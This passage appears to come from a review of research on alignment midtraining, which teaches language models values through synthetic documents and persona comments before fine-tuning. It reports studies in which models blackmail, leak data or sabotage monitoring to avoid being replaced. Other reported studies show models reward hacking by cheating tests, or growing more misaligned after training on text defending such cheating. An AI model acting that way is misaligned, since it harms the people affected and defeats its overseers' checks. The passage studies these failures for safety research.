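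One of their experiments shows that a model's test answers are related to what it writes freely. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned models gave extreme answers to open questions and also chose the misaligned option more often in the test.

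In the same experiment, the model trained with aligned documents was as vulnerable as the others to fine-tuning on the financial advice. Asked afterwards what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended "absolute censorship". Its good score before fine-tuning did not predict this. Harmless fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions left all the models' scores roughly unchanged.

### A persona that comments on the text

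Tice's documents describe AI systems from the outside. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead included text in the future assistant's own voice during pretraining. They use "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts. They see an ordinary chatbot as a mixture of many people's personas, and expect a model to adopt a single suitable persona more easily if it has already learned it.

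The method started with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and power. A language model then read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, citing the relevant articles. After a passage about a loan scam, for instance, the model might write that borrowers can't choose freely if the lender hides the interest rate. A special marker precedes each comment, and the same marker later introduces the assistant's replies.

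The researchers added comments to everything a classifier had flagged as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. The rest of each document can't draw on the comment, so the model still learns to continue the document as its author wrote it.

For posttraining, the researchers rewrote the replies in 300,000 conversations to express the same persona. They call this step persona binding and applied it to every model, including those that had not been trained on the comments.

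### Early and late comments

Minder's group trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The group included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only in midtraining for others, and at both stages for others.

One test offers four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. Another consists of moral dilemmas that the training never addressed, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much better the models with comments throughout pretraining did than the other models of the same size:

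| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | No comments | 2 | 18 |
| | Comments in midtraining only | 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions on the constitution | No comments | 6 | 18 |
| | Comments in midtraining only | 7 | 14 |

Early comments clearly improved the larger model's responses to the dilemmas, while late comments made no difference. The advantage was also greater in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each version was again trained only once. The exception was dilemmas about people who wanted to modify the model, where the version trained without comments was the least likely to resist. Resistance to modification is among safety researchers' main concerns.

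By contrast, comments at any stage made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones. The models had to write replies in this test, so it is better evidence of how they behave than a test where they choose between options. But it covers only refusals of harmful requests, and the gain was easy to remove. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, plain harmful requests succeeded 20–60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into that training prevented this.

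When the researchers used the original replies in posttraining instead of the rewritten ones, the benefit of early comments no longer showed up in the dilemmas. Pretraining had evidently prepared the model for the persona, but the model needed matching posttraining to express it.

Minder and colleagues conclude that posttraining can't install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but their evidence doesn't support such a general claim. They tried only one round of fine-tuning on single exchanges, without reinforcement learning, and OLMo 2 scored low in Tice's test without any such persona.

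### Why the two studies disagree on timing

Tice's group found that documents work when a developer adds them late, while Minder's group found that late comments leave a model's values unchanged. Minder's comparison is better controlled in one respect, because the early and late models learned from the same comments, whereas Tice's models with documents throughout had about eleven times as many synthetic tokens as those with late documents.

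Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Tice's documents deal with the same situations as the test, and a model can learn facts about a situation at any stage of training. Minder's dilemmas require the model to take values from comments on ordinary web pages and apply them to decisions by an AI system. Late training may be enough for Tice's test but not for Minder's. The jailbreak results fit this explanation, since the rewritten conversations included refusals of harmful requests and comments introduced late in training were sufficient.

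The two kinds of text also differ in content. When Minder's group rewrote the comments in the third person, in an experiment with the smaller model, most of their benefit on the constitution test disappeared. Tice's documents are also mostly in the third person, yet they had a large effect, perhaps because they directly describe what an AI system does and the comments don't. Testing each kind of text both early and late in training, in equal amounts and on the same model, would show whether timing or content explains the different results.

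## Synthetic documents added after pretraining

Examples of good behaviour usually have more than one explanation. If an assistant in the training conversations prefers cream cheese to Brie, a model may learn to like cheap things, American things or just cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that gave a reason for such preferences before training it on the examples, so that it would learn the intended lesson. In some experiments, the documents changed how a model behaved in situations that the examples didn't cover. In others, the effect faded with further training, and a few conflicting examples could reverse it.

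### From a statement of principles to a corpus

The documents are generated from a short statement of what the model should learn. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure, which they modelled on earlier studies, in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign sea voyages to trading crews. In one version, the clerks follow a charter. A crew qualifies for a voyage if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. In the other version, the clerks choose the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions price, so the researchers could make the two rules select the same crew or different ones by changing what the crews charge.

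They divided the charter into twelve topics, such as the skill requirement and what to do if no crew qualifies. Each topic came in two forms, a worked case and a general description. To make the same claim appear in many contexts, they combined 36 settings with 68 types of document, including manuals, newspaper articles, email threads and oral histories. A planning model proposed a title, audience and summary for each document. One plan was for an incident report called "Grounding of the Merrow", about a clerk who had not recorded a crew's skill check.

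Four language models wrote the documents, and each criticised and rewrote its own drafts. A judge model then rejected any document that misstated the rule, missed its topic, reasoned wrongly, invented new criteria or didn't read like a real text. Software discarded very short documents, near-duplicates and those that copied twelve words in a row from the rule. About 81% of the documents passed. The judge was also one of the four models that wrote the documents, so the checks were not fully independent.

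Baines and colleagues continued training pretrained models on these documents as plain text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Each model went through the standard charter collection of 47.5 million tokens four times, for a total of 190 million charter tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 million tokens of ordinary instructions and finally on 8,192 examples of crew assignments.

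### One set of examples, two values

Li and colleagues tested the cheese example on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both identically on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

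The effect may be less reliable than this suggests. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with several models, six of twelve comparisons showed a significant effect, one was borderline and five showed none. Llama showed the strongest effect for American culture but none for affordability.

Li's group also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on a user's behalf does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may soon be replaced, which it could prevent by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote principles about self-preservation that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two models with 32 billion parameters on documents about these principles, then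 fine-tuned them on single exchanges in which an assistant reasons and answers according to the principles.

The table shows how often the models took a harmful action, in per cent. In the "retest" columns, Baines and colleagues evaluated the models that Li's group had released:

| Training | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5, retest | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
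| Examples with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Adding the documents made a very large difference for Qwen 2.5. For Qwen 3, the examples accounted for most of the effect, and the documents added only about three points in the retest. The test situation was new to the models, but they had already met its theme because the principles deal with the motive that the situation provokes.

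With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result, not counting the documents themselves. For Qwen 3, this advantage disappeared at the largest number of examples. Li and colleagues found that 80,000 examples with reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without documents, though a harder test might still have shown a difference.

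### Reasons or format?

A document can give reasons that an example lacks, and it need not be a conversation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Anthropic that partly separate the effects of these two differences. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

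They generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned it on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new sets of transcripts while instructing the model to think carefully about things like honesty and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it also tended to discuss its reasons. Training on the best new set lowered misbehaviour to about 3%.

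Three million tokens of a very different dataset, "difficult advice", matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In the last preparation step, Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. Rewriting presumably improved the replies in ways other than adding reasons, so these results support carefully written answers in general more strongly than explanations in particular.

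None of this data consisted of documents, so explanations can evidently help in ordinary conversations too. To test the format, Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about the constitution into exchanges in which the assistant answers a user's question with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents knew the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the exchanges. The difference was small on open-ended questions, which depend more on conduct. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that the exchanges might also teach the assistant to invent facts about itself.

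Documents did change behaviour, however. A large collection about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described difficult but ordinary conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. They described what the character thought and felt as it set boundaries or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Tice's group had found that stories had little effect, but it used a much smaller model, and its plots often had nothing to do with an AI's decisions. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

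Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents with question-and-answer pairs more directly. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species, and a model judges whether each answer considers, for example, the severity of the harm. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%.

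This comparison heavily favours the documents. The model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens from the pairs, because the documents were much longer and only the answers in the pairs were used for learning. Unlike Li's documents, which explained a principle, these presented concern for animals as something competent institutions practise and as a source of better results, and their template cited invented research findings. A model could learn from this that kindness always leads to better results, which would guide it poorly when kindness doesn't.

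The results are also uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. In a separate experiment, documents by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% and 38.4% for documents that Grok and Claude models wrote from the same template. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to the quality of the writing, but a judge that gives higher marks to answers in its own style could produce the same pattern.

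Li and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of explanations on their own. They wrote three sets of principles with the same five rules. One set had only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed sub-rules of the same total length as the explanations. All three conditions used the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations worked best against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen 2.5 did this in 20% of cases after learning the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

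### After further training

Commercial models are trained a great deal after midtraining, mostly on skills. To test whether the documents' effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, so this was a mild test of whether the effect lasts.

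Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. This is weak evidence that the documents helped, because Anthropic changed many parts of its training at once and had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A perfect score on blackmail also doesn't rule out other failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a change to code, which Anthropic examined in later case studies of simulated workplaces.

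Unrelated training erased most of the effect in the animal experiment. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the score of the model trained on documents fell from 76.8% to 47.9%, while the model trained on questions and answers scored 41.7%. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%. Oddly, ordinary instructions had raised the question-and-answer model's score by eleven points, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the difference in format between its two rounds of training contributed. They also note that they added documents to a model already trained as an assistant, whereas Tice's group, whose effect lasted better, started from scratch.

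OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a larger test with documents from Tice's group. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, or about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on as many documents about badly behaved systems and gave a third no documents. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

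On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than Tice's group had found. In conversation, the models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the third model. The model trained on documents about bad AI systems did better on a test of concern for human well-being and worse on blackmail. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly.

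Later training can also make good behaviour generalise without such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. Poor results from fine-tuning on examples therefore do not show that only explanations can generalise.

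### A few conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues used their shipping world to test how much contrary training the documents' effect can withstand. They first fine-tuned their largest model, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, on assignments where the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew, then tested it on assignments where they favoured different crews. The model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about cheap crews. As with the cheese, the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples.

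The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that supported the opposite rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Smaller Gemma models were similarly sensitive to the change.

The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because the other examples were consistent with both rules. Training a model to fit its data favours a rule that fits all the examples over one that fits 98% of them. The result would be more worrying if most of the examples had clearly supported the charter.

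The researchers ran such an experiment when they retested Li's method. They trained Qwen 2.5 on documents and then on examples that clearly followed the principles, and replaced some of these examples with ones that violated them. With no violations, the model took a harmful action in 6% of cases. This rose to 31% when 2% of the examples violated the principles, and to 67%, the same rate as the untreated model, when 20% did. Without the documents, 2% violations raised the rate to 65%. Qwen 3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were violations. The documents therefore did protect the models, though less than Li's group had reported.

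Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even without conflicting examples. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 when they rewarded it for correct answers on such assignments. Most of these experiments used a single training run for each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

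### Rules without examples

Explanations would be most valuable for behaviour that a developer can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on examples that involved only five of the charter's seven deciding clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases when it was also trained on documents about them, and in 19% without the documents. Gemma 3 27B followed them in 37% of cases with the documents and 26% without. The documents helped, but neither model followed the two clauses reliably.

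Even this overstates the effect of explanation, because many of the documents contained worked cases. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

They repeated the test with an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The models read about all its rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only four of the eight rules that the researchers tested. Models of every size used the other four less often as fine-tuning went on. Perhaps they treated a feature's absence from the examples as evidence about how people write Python 4.

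These results qualify Li's more encouraging ones. Li's examples demonstrated the same principles as the test but in simpler situations, so the model had to apply a principle it had already seen used to a new setting. The shipping and programming tests required the model to apply a rule that the fine-tuning never demonstrated.

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Reinforcement learning often relies on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. A model is reward hacking when it passes the check without doing the task, for instance by ending the program before any test can run.

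A model that learns to cheat in this way may also become deceptive or help malicious users. This is emergent misalignment, as is the effect of fine-tuning on bad advice described in the previous section. Researchers have also caused it by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. A plausible explanation is that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with other misconduct, so learning one kind makes the others more likely.

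One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it has less reason to become an assistant that cheats in defiance of its developers. This works only if the developer controls the training prompts, so in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to give a model the same idea in advance by training it on synthetic documents.

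They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair weaknesses. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents, then gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing them. Their measure of misalignment combined eight scores from conversations with an automated auditor and two from situations in which the model could blackmail someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system or could falsely accuse a colleague.

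All the models that discovered the trick ended up cheating nearly every time. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without documents, and from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with them. The difference has a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

The documents had already made the model somewhat more willing to sabotage monitoring before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. They think the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. It is hard to defend cheating without mentioning why people object to it. One document, for example, begins by recalling that a boat-racing program that circled for points once seemed like a warning. Baines and colleagues cite evidence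 that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations.

Jose and Stastny also used documents to teach a model a new association. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people or systems who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often, while learning to cheat without the documents made no meaningful difference. They conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one learned from far more pretraining text.

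This conclusion rests on one model, one set of coding problems and a modest number of documents. It is consistent with the value rankings of Minder and colleagues' models. Only the models trained with comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first, while those given comments in midtraining alone put learning and creativity first, as did the model without comments.

Midtraining can help if the developer also controls the later prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes teaching a model a marker for a separate mode, then including that marker in the prompts during reinforcement learning on risky advice. When the marker was absent, the model's misalignment was about as low as with inoculation prompting. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that related cues in a conversation can bring the bad behaviour back, and that inoculation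 prompting gives only partial protection against the effects of reward hacking. Jose and Stastny cite one replication attempt that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

### Where the results conflict

The six main studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them is clean:

| Study | Model | Documents | Later training | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
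| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 41 million tokens on principles and reasons | Examples that follow the principles | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet and Haiku models | Constitution and stories | General conversations, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Large, and it lasted |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Llama, 8 billion | 5 million tokens on AI and animals | Unrelated instructions | Advantage gone after 5,000 examples |
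| OpenAI | Size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios | Reasoning, without safety training | None on average in agentic tests |
| Baines and colleagues | GLM, 110 billion | 190 million tokens on a charter | Ambiguous examples, 2% conflicting | Reversed |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama, 70 billion | 200 million tokens in defence of reward hacking | Rewards for cheating | More misaligned |

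The studies with the weakest results include the two largest models of known size and the three largest stated amounts of text, so neither model size nor the number of tokens explains the pattern. The quality of the documents could matter more. OpenAI's documents recount what fictional systems did in particular situations, while those of Li's group and Anthropic also set out principles and the character behind them. Anthropic's researchers found that the quality of conversations had large effects, and the same may be true of documents, but no one has run OpenAI's experiment with Anthropic's texts.

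Later training seems to explain more of the conflict between these results. The documents had large, lasting effects when later training supported what they taught. The effect faded when later training was unrelated, and when later training contradicted the documents, the model largely followed the later training. This makes OpenAI's result less surprising, because its models never had examples of good conduct for the documents to build on. Li's group also found that documents without such examples had far less effect than the two together.

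The results also depend on the choice of test. OpenAI saw a clear effect on questions close to the documents and little or none further away, so a study that asked only the close questions would have reported a success. Li's and Anthropic's tests differed more from their training data in format, but they concerned self-preservation and ethical conflict, which the principles covered directly or in spirit. An experiment would separate these explanations if it trained the same model on principles, scenarios or neither, then applied the same reasoning training with and without good examples.

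### Stating a principle and acting on it

Jose and Stastny's model described reward hacking favourably when asked directly and in related tasks, and it defended that view in debates and under hostile prompts. It also approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. A developer who relied on these answers would have concluded that the inoculation had worked.

Baines and colleagues found the same split between what a model says and what it does. The model that had gone from following the charter 90% of the time to 13% still knew the clauses, and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a model that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow the options, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It is unclear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring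 them.

Anthropic's evidence is more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues found that, among models trained on different amounts and kinds of constitution documents, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions better and blackmailed less. But all these models had similar general fine-tuning after the documents, so a better set of documents could have improved both knowledge and conduct. The correlation does not show that knowledge would still predict conduct after training that encouraged contrary behaviour. In their reinforcement learning runs, recall improved without a matching improvement on open-ended questions.

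They also asked models what Claude thinks about a subject and, separately, what "you" think. The answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn about the intended character without fully adopting it.

A developer can test whether a model acts on a principle by making the principle more expensive to follow. In the shipping test, the crew that the charter required cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest on average, and Baines and colleagues varied the difference. The model trained on charter documents and ambiguous examples kept choosing the required crew as its price rose. Once the training included the 2% of conflicting examples, the model chose that crew less often the more it cost.
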